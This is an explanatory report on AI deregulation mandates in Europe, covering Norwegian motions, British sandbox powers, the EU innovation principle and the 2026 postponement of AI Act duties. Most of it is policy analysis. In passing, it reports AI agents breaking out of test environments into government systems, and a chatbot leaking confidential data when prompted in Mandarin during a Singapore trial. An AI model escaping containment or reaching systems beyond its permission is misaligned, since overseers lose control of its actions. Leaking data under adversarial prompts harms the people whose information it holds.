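# Removing barriers to AI: deregulatory mandates and later safety oversight in Europe and Asia

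## What it means to remove barriers to AI, and how to judge the effect on safety

In 2025 Christian Tybring-Gjedde, a member of Norway's parliament, the Storting, proposed a plan to make the country a leading user and developer of artificial intelligence (AI). In *Representantforslag 235 S (2024–2025)*, he argued that Norway's standing would depend less on strategies and regulations than on how quickly it could mobilise capital, skills and trust, and that the EU was concentrating on regulation while the United States and China invested. The plan included a state fund for AI infrastructure. It also asked the government to set up a national framework of temporary, controlled exemptions from existing rules for testing AI in different sectors, a request reprinted in the committee's report on the motion, Stortinget's *Innst. 414 S (2024–2025)*.

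A barrier-removal mandate is a law, motion, strategy or instruction telling government to clear legal obstacles to developing or using AI. Parliaments and governments in the European Union, Britain, the Nordic countries and East Asia have debated or adopted such mandates. The mandates all assume that firms and public agencies hold back because the rules forbid a product, leave its status unclear, or cost too much to follow. Many also come with a promise that nobody will lose protection. For example, the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the EU's main AI law, describes the changes as coming "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights".

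Such a promise is easy to write. Its effect depends on what happens afterwards to safety oversight: the legal duties on AI developers and users, and the powers, staff and actions of the bodies that enforce them.

Tybring-Gjedde wanted testing to go ahead under exemptions, but two other members of the Storting wanted rules first. In the 2022–2023 session, Torgeir Knag Fylkesnes and Marian Hussein asked for a halt to the public sector's adoption of new commercial AI tools until the government had written rules for them, as Stortinget's *Innst. 152 S (2023–2024)* records.

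### The instruments

Under an innovation principle, lawmakers must assess a measure's effect on innovation before they adopt it. People usually contrast this with the older precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to take protective measures before a harm is scientifically certain. The two principles do not strictly contradict each other, because lawmakers could estimate how much innovation a protective measure would prevent and still find the measure justified.

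A growth duty works at a later stage, when regulators apply existing rules. In Britain, it legally requires regulators to "have regard" to economic growth, which means they must consider it but need not put it first. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the planned Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen the duty for bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and would let ministers give regulators "strategic steers". Another firm, Pinsent Masons, quotes the government as saying that growth should weigh more "without undermining regulators' core objectives".

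A regulatory sandbox lets a few selected firms or agencies test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The term covers two different arrangements. In a guidance sandbox, the law applies in full and the regulator advises participants on how to comply. In an exemption sandbox, the state suspends or modifies named legal rules for participants.

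Writers use the word "sandbox" inconsistently. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, uses one definition for both schemes that relax rules and schemes that only offer advice. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) bases its definition on "relaxed regulatory conditions", so a scheme that offers only advice would barely count. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reserves the term for schemes that modify or disapply rules and calls the rest "advisory". Readers therefore need to know which kind a writer means when assessing a claim that sandboxes are safe or that they work.

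Under the British plan for exemption sandboxes, officials identify a law that blocks a product, and the government legislates for a sandbox. Firms apply, agree the scope and safeguards with the authorities, and then test on the live market for a fixed period, during which the authorities can pause or stop the trial. At the end, the government decides whether to make the change permanent for everyone. It is contested whether any rules would be off limits. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords whether safety obligations would be among the red lines that a sandbox could never modify. According to Hansard (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the powers "would operate with robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety". This is a weaker assurance than a list of rules that sandboxes cannot modify.

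Delays and grace periods both give firms more time, and people often confuse them. A delay moves the date on which a duty begins to apply, so until then firms have no obligation under it and regulators have nothing to enforce. With a grace period, the duty applies from the original date, but for a stated time the authorities withhold penalties, and sometimes investigations too. If they withhold only penalties, a regulator can still investigate a firm, tell it that it is breaking the law, and learn how firms are coping. If they also withhold investigations, a grace period differs very little from a delay.

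Two more instruments shape the content of the law. A promotion law consists mostly of support for AI, such as national plans, a coordinating body and research funding, with few duties on firms and few or no penalties. A ceiling on national rules is a commitment not to go beyond what a shared regime, usually EU law, already requires. TechSverige, the Swedish technology industry's association, argued for one in *A sigh of relief for new AI rules* (2025), saying that special Swedish requirements would add to firms' burden and create differences within the EU's single market. Such a ceiling does not loosen existing rules, but it prevents additions, including any that a national regulator might later find it needs.

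The last instrument is a ministerial power to disapply statutes, which lets a minister set aside or rewrite parts of an existing law without taking a new one through parliament. Exemption sandboxes generally depend on a similar power, because a regulator cannot waive a statute on its own authority. The OECD advises governments to make the legal basis clear by including an "experimentation clause" in the statute, which allows temporary exemptions from it.

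### How much force a mandate has

A motion has far less legal effect than a statute, though its language may be stronger. Norwegian motions typically take the form "the Storting asks the government to…", as in the 2023 request for a "digital legal wash", a survey of laws that are unclear when applied to AI, in Stortinget's *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)*. If the chamber adopts such a request, the government comes under political pressure to act and report back. The vote itself gives firms no new rights and takes no powers from regulators, and the government can sometimes satisfy the request with a report.

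A framework law is binding, but it mainly sets goals and assigns responsibilities, leaving the detail to later decrees. Its effect therefore depends on whether ministers write those decrees and what the decrees contain. British MPs argued over this kind of delegation in May 2025, while debating a product safety bill. The MP who moved an amendment to limit ministers' discretion objected to the bill's "sweeping powers" for the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, to change regulations through delegated legislation (Hansard, 2025).

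A delegated power lets somebody other than the legislature change the law directly, so the limits written into it matter more than anything else about it. The 2026 EU regulation gives a narrow power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which may limit certain AI requirements for products that other EU safety laws already cover, but only where those laws give equivalent protection. The British proposal is broader. Ministers could set aside legislation they regard as blocking innovation and later make the change permanent. A commentator in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* called this "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", the British nickname for powers that let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by order. The commentator meant it as praise, arguing that Parliament cannot legislate as fast as technology changes.

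### The EU AI Act in outline

Several mandates target the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems.

Nine banned practices are at the top, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026.

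High-risk systems come next, meaning AI with a listed sensitive use, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit applicants, or AI in a regulated product, such as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Their providers must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and show that their systems comply before selling them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

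Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, have separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models. Sarah Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, lists these among the obligations that stayed on schedule. Most other AI systems face no new duties.

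National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each member state must open at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act. Participants remain liable for damage they cause, but a firm that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines. These schemes are therefore close to guidance sandboxes, with some relief from penalties.

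### Two predictions

Sceptics of barrier removal predict that oversight will weaken even if no one repeals a safety law. They expect delays to be renewed, because a firm that has seen one deadline move has less reason to prepare for the next, and the unreadiness that justified the first postponement can then justify another. They also expect regulators' duties to conflict. An agency that must both protect the public and consider growth can defend almost any decision to leave a product alone, and a firm facing enforcement has another ground for complaint.

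Sceptics also worry about staffing. The OECD reckons that drawing up testing agreements and exemptions usually takes a few dedicated people. Regulators often lack the technical expertise and project management skills to supervise complex AI systems, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which summarises a November 2025 webinar with officials and experts from seven countries. Trials and inspections largely require the same people, so an agency with a fixed budget may inspect less if it opens a sandbox.

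Supporters predict that oversight will become more realistic. They start from the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they know more, it is too entrenched to control. Supervised trials offer a way to learn early. In a testing pilot organised by Singapore, described in the OECD's webinar summary, a chatbot that safely handled English queries leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. A review of the paperwork would probably have missed the leak.

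They also argue that enforcing a duty too soon can achieve little. EU legislators gave this as their reason for the postponement in 2026. The technical standards that tell firms how to comply and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late, which made the burden heavier than expected. On this view, extra time lets the standards catch up and regulators learn the technology. Spain offers slight support for this, as in December 2025 its AI supervision agency published guidance on the AI Act's requirements that drew on its sandbox pilot.

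Both predictions can come true in one country, if one agency learns from its trials while another loses inspectors to them. For any given delay, though, they imply different outcomes over the next few years. If the sceptics are right, the new date should also slip and the gaps used to justify the delay should persist. If the supporters are right, the standards should arrive, the duty should apply on the new date, and an authority with trained staff should be there to enforce it.

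### Five tests

Motives are hard to establish, and ministers who remove a safeguard rarely describe it that way. In most countries, readers can check the following against public records.

1. Duties in force and their dates. For each duty, this means the date the legislature first set, the date that now stands, and whether the duty binds anyone today. A duty that does not yet apply counts as absent, however strict its wording.

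2. Powers to inspect or stop. Can any public body demand access to an AI system, require reports of incidents, or order a developer to halt? Britain supplies a useful checklist. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in the country's regime, and its list of gaps also covers mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop.

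3. Staff and money. The relevant figures are the number of people working on AI enforcement and their budget, before and after the mandate. If an agency staffed its sandbox by moving inspectors, a stable headcount would hide the loss.

4. Actual investigations or refusals. These include fines and orders, and also rejected sandbox applications and trials that a regulator ended early. A count of zero is ambiguous, because it fits both a well-behaved industry and a regulator that is not looking.

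5. Rules changed because of trial evidence, whether loosened or tightened. The record should show the authority relying on the trial. Few cases will pass, since the OECD finds that sandboxes rarely lead straight to new regulation and that the changes tend to be to guidance. A tightened rule is the more convincing sign of learning, because a government that set up a trial in order to relax a rule already leaned towards relaxing it.

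The tests can conflict. A regulator may have wide powers but no staff to use them, or it may open many investigations under older privacy or product safety laws while the new AI duties are not yet in force. In such cases, investigations matter more than the text of the AI law, at least for people the systems affect now.

### Why cause is hard to prove

Even if the tests gave a clear answer in some country, it would be uncertain whether the mandate produced the result, because nobody can observe the same country without it. States that set out to remove barriers already differ from the rest in their industries and in how strict their laws were. Other events can also affect the result. The Commons committee describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. If Britain tightens its law after that, the incidents would explain the change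 at least as well as anything officials learned in a sandbox.

Evidence from sandboxes is also limited because the regulator chooses who takes part. The OECD advises regulators to set eligibility criteria that pick out the most promising applicants. That is sensible for running a trial, but firms that get in are likely to be more careful than average, and they know that a regulator is watching. Even a trial that went perfectly would therefore provide little evidence of how the rest of the market behaves. *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes*, an article on the method of legal experiments, notes that it is often unclear whether the trial or something else caused the result (internal validity) and whether the result would hold outside the trial (external validity). *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that a sandbox directly helps only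 its participants.

Good design would reduce these problems. The OECD recommends collecting baseline data before a test begins, fixing the criteria for success in advance and, for complex trials, hiring an independent evaluator. It also notes that regulators and participants normally draw up testing plans in strict confidence, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the criteria changed. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of legal experiments in France. It found that authorities had sometimes extended measures before anyone had evaluated them, and had used experiments to support decisions they had already made.

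Most AI mandates are also very new. The regulation postponing the EU's high-risk duties took effect only in July 2026, and that same month the British government was still saying it would seek sandbox powers. Nobody knows yet whether the EU will keep to its new dates. Financial regulation has a longer record, dating from 2016, but its lessons come from products such as payment services, which differ from a general-purpose AI model in how widely a failure could spread.

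The remaining evidence is circumstantial and varies in strength. The strongest is a document in which an authority changes a rule and cites a trial as the reason. The order of events also helps, because a mandate cannot have caused a safeguard to lapse before the mandate existed. Comparisons between similar countries are weaker but still useful. Sweden and Finland, for example, both apply the EU AI Act, so the Act's text alone cannot explain any differences in their regulators' powers or workloads.

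## The European Union's "innovation principle", 2013 to 2026

The EU's innovation principle is older than its AI legislation, and the companies that promoted it were mainly worried about rules on products such as chemicals. In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve multinationals wrote to the presidents of the European Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament to complain about how the EU regulated risk. They asked officials to assess and address the effect of every policy or regulatory decision on innovation "as a driver for jobs and growth". The twelve companies were investing more than €21 billion a year in innovation, according to *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (Reins and Ala-Lahti, 2025).

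The idea came from the European Risk Forum, a Brussels organisation that calls itself a think tank. Until September 2018 its members included the chemical companies BASF, Bayer and Dow, the oil company Chevron, and the tobacco companies British American Tobacco and Philip Morris. Large French companies ran a parallel campaign for something harder to grant, a principle of innovation in the French constitution as a counterweight to precaution, and failed.

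### From a letter to official guidance

Most public knowledge of the next steps comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained the correspondence under freedom of information laws. In November 2014 the Forum sent a second letter, this time with 22 signatories, to Jean-Claude Juncker, the new Commission president. On 22 June 2015 it published a joint paper with two business lobbies, BusinessEurope and the European Roundtable of Industrialists, asking the EU to evaluate its initiatives systematically against an "innovation checklist". The same day the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, asked in a speech how regulation could rest on an innovation principle as well as a precautionary one. A few months later the Commission's research department included the principle in a staff document, citing only the joint paper as its source.

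The Netherlands chaired the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, in the first half of 2016 and made innovation a theme of its term. Officials from other countries did not know the innovation principle, so the lobby groups held a breakfast briefing for them. Ministers endorsed the principle in late May. Governments disagreed over whether to add that it left the precautionary principle intact, and settled on a footnote saying that "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle".

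By 2017 the principle was also in the Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission's guidance for its staff on preparing laws. It appears in a tool on research and innovation, now numbered 22.

### What the tool involves

Before the Commission proposes an important law, its staff usually write an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's independent quality checker, reviews the draft assessment and can reject it with a negative opinion.

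Tool 22 applies at three stages. At the start, staff should look ahead for technologies that a future law might affect. During the impact assessment, they should consider five matters, which Reins and Ala-Lahti list:

- whether the rules are flexible and neutral between technologies;
- whether compliance costs would dull the incentive to innovate;
- whether firms can tell what the law requires;
- whether the deadlines are realistic;
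- whether the rules would work consistently across countries and sectors.

Finally, staff should consider ways to let a law adapt, such as clauses that allow experiments or provisions that expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. The tool also introduced "innovation deals", in which a company could bring the Commission a regulatory obstacle and a proposed solution. Few companies used them, and the Commission has let them fade out.

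None of this is compulsory. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission's research department by Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), makes clear that officials may draft a law without consulting Tool 22. The Commission also softened the principle's purpose. The chief executives had spoken of jobs and growth, whereas the Commission's working definition favours innovations that serve the EU's environmental, social and economic goals. This aim is broader and vaguer, because nobody has settled which innovations count.

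### Its legal status beside precaution

The precautionary principle is much more firmly established in law than the innovation principle. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it a basis of EU environmental policy, and the EU's courts apply it. In several cases they have put environmental protection ahead of a company's economic interests. But protective measures must be proportionate, meaning they may not go further than the risk justifies.

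No Treaty article mentions an innovation principle. The EU's courts can recognise general principles of law that the Treaties don't mention, as they did with proportionality before the Treaty of Maastricht codified it in 1992, but no EU court has done so for innovation. Reins and Ala-Lahti conclude that it remains policy guidance. The law article *The Innovation Principle* takes a more favourable view, deriving the principle from the freedom of research and economic freedoms that EU law already protects. On this reading, lawmakers balance innovation against precaution through the proportionality test. But if so, companies could already rely on those freedoms, and the new name adds little.

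The innovation principle appears in a few binding laws, with modest consequences. The 2021 regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, mentions it in recital 6, but recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties on their own. The Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, on manufacturing clean technologies, calls on policymakers to apply the principle when they prepare, review or revise policy. Neither law directs safety regulators to reduce enforcement. Ministers also mentioned the principle, alongside precaution and proportionality, in the Council's 2020 conclusions on sandboxes, but such conclusions are non-binding political statements.

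### The lobbying record and the defence

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that industries with risky products designed the principle to weaken the laws that restrict them. Its best evidence is a record of a March 2015 meeting at which the Forum told the Commission's research department that some legislation "deliberately 'stigmatises' certain product groups" and should trigger the innovation principle. The Forum's example was REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. The Forum had also once described the precautionary principle as inconsistent with scientific policymaking, but later presented it as complementary to the innovation principle.

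The tobacco companies disappeared from the Forum's membership list in September 2018, just after the Observatory filed its information requests. The Forum's chair, Dirk Hudig, replied that they had left voluntarily and had played no part in launching or promoting the principle. However, the Observatory found British American Tobacco listed as a participant in a 2017 meeting with the Commission about the principle.

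Critics in the European Parliament worry most about when the principle is applied. Commission staff use it before a draft reaches elected politicians, so a protective measure could be dropped without public debate, according to *The "innovation principle" is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry*, an article by the Parliament's green group, Greens/EFA. The European Trade Union Confederation warned that workers' rights could suffer in the same way.

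Defenders reply that the principle only adds a check. The Chemical Industries Association, which represents British producers, says that without it officials systematically consider only human health and the environment. This is wrong, because Commission impact assessments must already identify significant economic effects. Andrea Renda and Felice Simonelli made a better case in a 2019 evaluation for the Commission. They accepted that the idea came from industry but argued that the Commission had since developed it carefully, and that established companies had not asked for precaution to be sacrificed. Their argument draws on research suggesting that strict, well-designed regulation can prompt companies to innovate. The Forum's remarks about REACH are hard to reconcile with their claim about companies' motives, but do not refute their claim about what the Commission did with the idea.

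Free-market critics have complained that the Commission changed the innovation principle too much. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *A British Innovation Principle* (2021), the EU version mixes general support for innovation with industrial policy, in which governments try to pick desirable technologies. This complaint would make little sense if the EU principle had simply become a means of deregulation.

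The correspondence is therefore good evidence of who wanted the principle and why, but much weaker evidence that any protection was lost because of it.

### Whether it changed any law

Renda and colleagues examined all 219 impact assessments that the Commission published from 2020 to 2025, using AI to help analyse the text. By their scoring, innovation was at least moderately relevant to about two thirds of them. Yet only one cited the tool, then number 21, and only two named the innovation principle, one on criteria for climate-friendly investment and the other on a research partnership on measurement. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised the treatment of innovation in 54 cases but never referred to the principle.

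Staff may have followed the guidance without citing it. But 40 of the assessments, or 18%, explicitly examined effects on research and innovation, compared with 35% in the Board's own count for 2017 and 2018. The two counts may have used different methods, so the fall could be smaller than it looks, but one would not expect a fall if staff were increasingly applying the principle.

Renda and colleagues judge the principle "moderately helpful, but not transformative", and say that it rarely led staff to change their preferred option. The department that commissioned their study promotes the principle, and Renda led the outside study behind the AI Act's impact assessment, as disclosed in the text. If these interests had any influence, they should have biased the study towards finding a larger effect, so its low numbers are more believable.

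Only the assessment for the AI Act, published with the Commission's proposal in April 2021, cited the tool. Renda and colleagues consider it the best example of the principle at work. Commission staff considered the risk that costly rules would drive developers abroad or keep small firms out of the market. To address this risk, the proposal limited strict duties to high-risk uses and relied on voluntary codes for the rest. It also provided for sandboxes offering guidance, in which authorities would have to suspend a test if serious risks to safety or fundamental rights appeared.

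Even here the principle's influence is uncertain. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that anyone proposing to regulate AI would have had to study the effects on innovation anyway. The one assessment that cited Tool 22 accompanied a law that created new safety duties. When the EU later postponed some of those duties through the Digital Omnibus, the Commission carried out no full impact assessment and did not mention Tool 22, so the tool was not what weakened or delayed those protections.

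These figures cannot resolve the Greens' worry about timing, because they may miss proposals that officials abandoned early or softened before the assessment appeared. The Observatory's documents show which laws the Forum hoped to loosen, but not whether it succeeded. Showing that the principle had deprived the public of a protection would require drafts from before and after officials applied it, and a record of why the text changed.

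Reins and Ala-Lahti instead criticise the principle as "superfluous", because the EU's treaties already commit it to economic growth and to scientific and technological advance as part of sustainable development, and proportionality already makes authorities consider the costs of a precaution. *Towards an innovation principle* (Garnett, Van Calster and Reins, 2018), which Reins co-wrote earlier, raised the possibility in its subtitle that the principle was "an industry trump". Although redundancy is the main objection in the later article, Reins and Ala-Lahti also see dangers in some of the recommended designs. For example, a provision that lapses automatically could remove a safeguard before anyone understands the technology's full effects.

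The Commission has used the principle inconsistently. Its 2022 innovation agenda omits it, but a later life sciences strategy brings it back, according to the Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*. A separate competitiveness check, which the Commission introduced in 2023, covers much of the same ground. Staff applied the check in 29 of the 80 assessments that Renda and colleagues date after its introduction, so its use is already far more visible than that of Tool 22.

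### The European Innovation Act

In 2025 the Commission began work on a law that might have given the principle more force. On its page about the planned law, *European Innovation Act*, it suggested "innovation-proofing" legislation through an "innovation stress test" as officials prepared or revised it. Some lobbyists wanted this too, including EAIF (2025), whose statement asked for a stress test on all new and revised EU legislation and less red tape for startups. The Commission's consultation that summer and autumn drew 202 responses and 336 position papers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC concludes public consultation on European Innovation Act* (2025), and an EU-wide framework for sandboxes was among the main requests.

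The Commission planned to publish its proposal, which was meant to make legislation friendlier to innovators, in the first quarter of 2026. It missed that date because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks new legislation, had issued negative opinions, as Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026) reported in March.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission finally proposed the Act. Its announcement, reprinted in Europalov's *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, describes two main parts:

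- The first should help companies raise money against patents and other intellectual property, through a common method of valuing them and a digital marketplace for trading them.
- The second would create a common procedure for public bodies that buy research and development.

The Commission does not mention the stress test in this announcement. Without a stress test, staff have only the voluntary guidance they already had. The proposal's title lists only one existing law for amendment, the regulation on EU trade marks, so the Act does not look like a way to loosen safety law. It would be a regulation, binding throughout the EU once adopted, but its announced measures concern finance and procurement and would not change AI developers' duties.

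### Sandboxes in a separate, non-binding text

The Commission had said the Act would include a standard legal definition of sandboxes and basic principles for them. In September 2025 national ministers encouraged clear, "unbureaucratic" rules for EU-wide sandboxes, and in January 2026 Germany and Italy jointly backed a common framework. *Boosting research and innovation in the EU*, a briefing by Evroux and Esteves Fuinhas for Parliament's research service, reports that a parliamentary resolution that month also described sandboxes as a useful part of an innovation-friendly system.

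The Commission instead put sandboxes in a separate proposal for a Council Recommendation, published on the same day as the Act. Recommendations are not binding, so governments could ignore this one even after ministers adopted it. It also would not give regulators the legal power that an exemption sandbox needs.

The proposal covers areas where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes, so the sandboxes that the AI Act requires would keep their own rules. According to the announcement in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), innovators would get more room to test new solutions while "public interests remain protected", but the Commission names no specific rules there that a sandbox must leave in place. The Council of the EU's earlier definition, quoted in its *Draft non-paper on regulatory sandboxes* (2021), was similarly general and referred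 to "appropriate safeguards". Such wording could describe either a guidance sandbox or an exemption sandbox. The Commission also says that sandboxes would show authorities how rules may need review, which leaves open whether a trial would lead to looser or tighter rules.

Neither text has had a final vote. Parliament and the Council must both agree to the Act, and the latest step Europalov lists for it is a status report by Parliament's research service on 16 October 2026. Ministers can adopt the Recommendation without a vote in Parliament. EU legislation of this kind is slow even when it has priority. The institutions named the related European research act as a priority in April 2026, but hoped for a political agreement only by the end of 2027.

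## The European Union's delay of its own AI Act

The innovation principle left the AI Act's safety duties intact, but a later law postponed many of them. The Commission proposed this law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 (an omnibus is one law that amends several others). Under the proposal, the duties on high-risk systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into products. They would start by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation step and made these deadlines the fixed start dates.

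Negotiators had little time, because the first high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. They had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over how the Act should fit with older product safety laws, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Later changes were mainly technical, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

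### Before and after

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting tools | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | Each state needs one by 2 August 2026 | Each state needs one by 2 August 2027; the AI Office may also open one for the whole EU |
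| AI literacy | Firms must do their best to ensure that staff know enough about AI | Firms must take measures to support staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any level |
| Registration of systems in a sensitive field that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Entry in an EU database, with a summary of the provider's reasons | Entry still compulsory, but without the reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale |
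| Small mid-cap firms (too big to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 staff) | Same rules as large firms | Simpler documentation, lower maximum fines, priority in the AI Office's sandbox |
| Overlap with product law | Machinery with high-risk AI falls under both the AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law alone sets the detailed requirements, and the Commission must add AI safety rules to it |

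Postponing the high-risk duties enlarges the group of systems exempt from them, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool for private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Legislators made clear in the preamble that a single unit on sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Software companies revise their products often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but that depends on which changes regulators consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

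The regulation also permanently narrows the definition of high-risk AI in products. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that saves electricity in a lift would fall outside the definition unless a fault in it could trap or injure passengers.

The change is larger for machinery makers. The Commission must write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, to take effect by 2 August 2028. The legislators promise a consistent level of protection, but whether machinery users get it depends on how the Commission drafts those rules. For other products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties duplicate safeguards in product law.

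The concession on fines can be large for an individual firm. For most of the Act's duties, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million. The higher fines for banned practices are unchanged.

### Was the delay justified?

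The legislators justified the delay by citing late standards and late national authorities, and the standards bodies' record supports the claim about standards.

A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into procedures that a firm can follow. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and no draft reached public consultation until the end of October 2025, when the one on quality management did. That month they also adopted emergency measures, such as letting drafts skip a final vote, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

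Work on the standards had therefore slipped by about 20 months, while the legislators postponed the first high-risk duties by 16 months. Under the original plan, firms would have had 15 months between the standards and the duties. If CEN and CENELEC meet their new target, firms will have about a year. The length of the delay fits the official explanation and does not suggest that the legislators used the missing standards as an excuse to shelve the duties.

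Yet firms could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but the Commission had not done so. It had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Many governments had missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities. Public bodies thus caused much of the unreadiness that the postponement was meant to address.

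The shortage of authorities is a better argument for delaying the rules on some kinds of AI than on others. Some products need a certificate from an outside body, which a firm can't obtain if its government has approved no such body. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need outside assessment. Providers of CV-sorting or credit-scoring tools assess their own systems. The lack of a national authority would have left their work unchecked, which is a reason to set one up, but it would not have stopped them from complying.

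To ease the shortage, the regulation lets bodies that already certify products also assess high-risk AI if they apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. This should help manufacturers who seek certificates early.

The new dates could face the same problem. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties begin. Under the original Act, its template for monitoring plans was due six months before the duties were to begin. In the preamble, the legislators tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". The regulation does not allow the Commission to move the dates itself, so another postponement would need a new law and another vote in Parliament.

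Under the Commission's original plan for a floating date, the duties for stand-alone systems could have started in mid-2027 if the standards arrived by the end of 2026 and the Commission promptly confirmed that they were adequate. The fixed date gives firms certainty, but the public may wait about six months longer for those duties than the official reason for the delay requires.

### Sandboxes and Spain's early trial

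The Act's guidance sandboxes are the main formal way for regulators to learn during the delay. Several states may share one, and the new text requires data protection authorities to take part when a trial involves personal data.

The regulation also allows more testing outside sandboxes. Makers of AI for regulated products may now test it in real-world conditions before sale, as developers of stand-alone systems already could. For products still governed mainly by their own safety laws, a group that now includes machinery, each government can decide whether to allow such tests. A government that allows them must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan and protections for health, safety and fundamental rights.

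The number of states that already had a working sandbox depends on what qualifies as one. Denmark's data protection and digital agencies opened one for AI in 2024, but it began with advice on data protection. Spain was the first state to build a scheme around the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Its government announced the pilot with the Commission in 2022, passed the necessary decree in November 2023 and chose twelve high-risk systems in April 2025. The companies behind these systems applied the requirements to their products, with help from officials and outside advisers, before any of the requirements became binding on them.

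The pilot's main public result is the set of 16 guides that Spain's AI supervision agency published in December 2025, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. They gave firms practical advice while the European standards were still missing. They are not binding, and the agency will need to revise them where the 2026 regulation changed the Act. The pilot clarified existing rules but did not lead the EU to loosen or tighten any particular high-risk requirement. Because it covered only twelve systems, all from companies that volunteered, the pilot can't show how much compliance would cost the whole market.

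The new deadline makes it unlikely that results from other countries' sandboxes will be available when the high-risk duties begin. Under the Act, authorities send their first annual report a year after opening a sandbox. A government that opens one on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, would report in August 2028, eight months after the duties on stand-alone systems begin.

### Objections from both sides

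The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They supported simplification in principle but worried that a delay would leave people without the high-risk safeguards while AI was spreading quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties. They also opposed the Commission's proposals to end registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk and to replace firms' AI literacy duty with encouragement from governments.

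Their opinion did not prevent the delay, but the final text is closer to their position than the proposal was. It keeps the registration requirement and a weaker version of firms' literacy duty. It also lets more firms use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to find and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary", the test the two bodies wanted.

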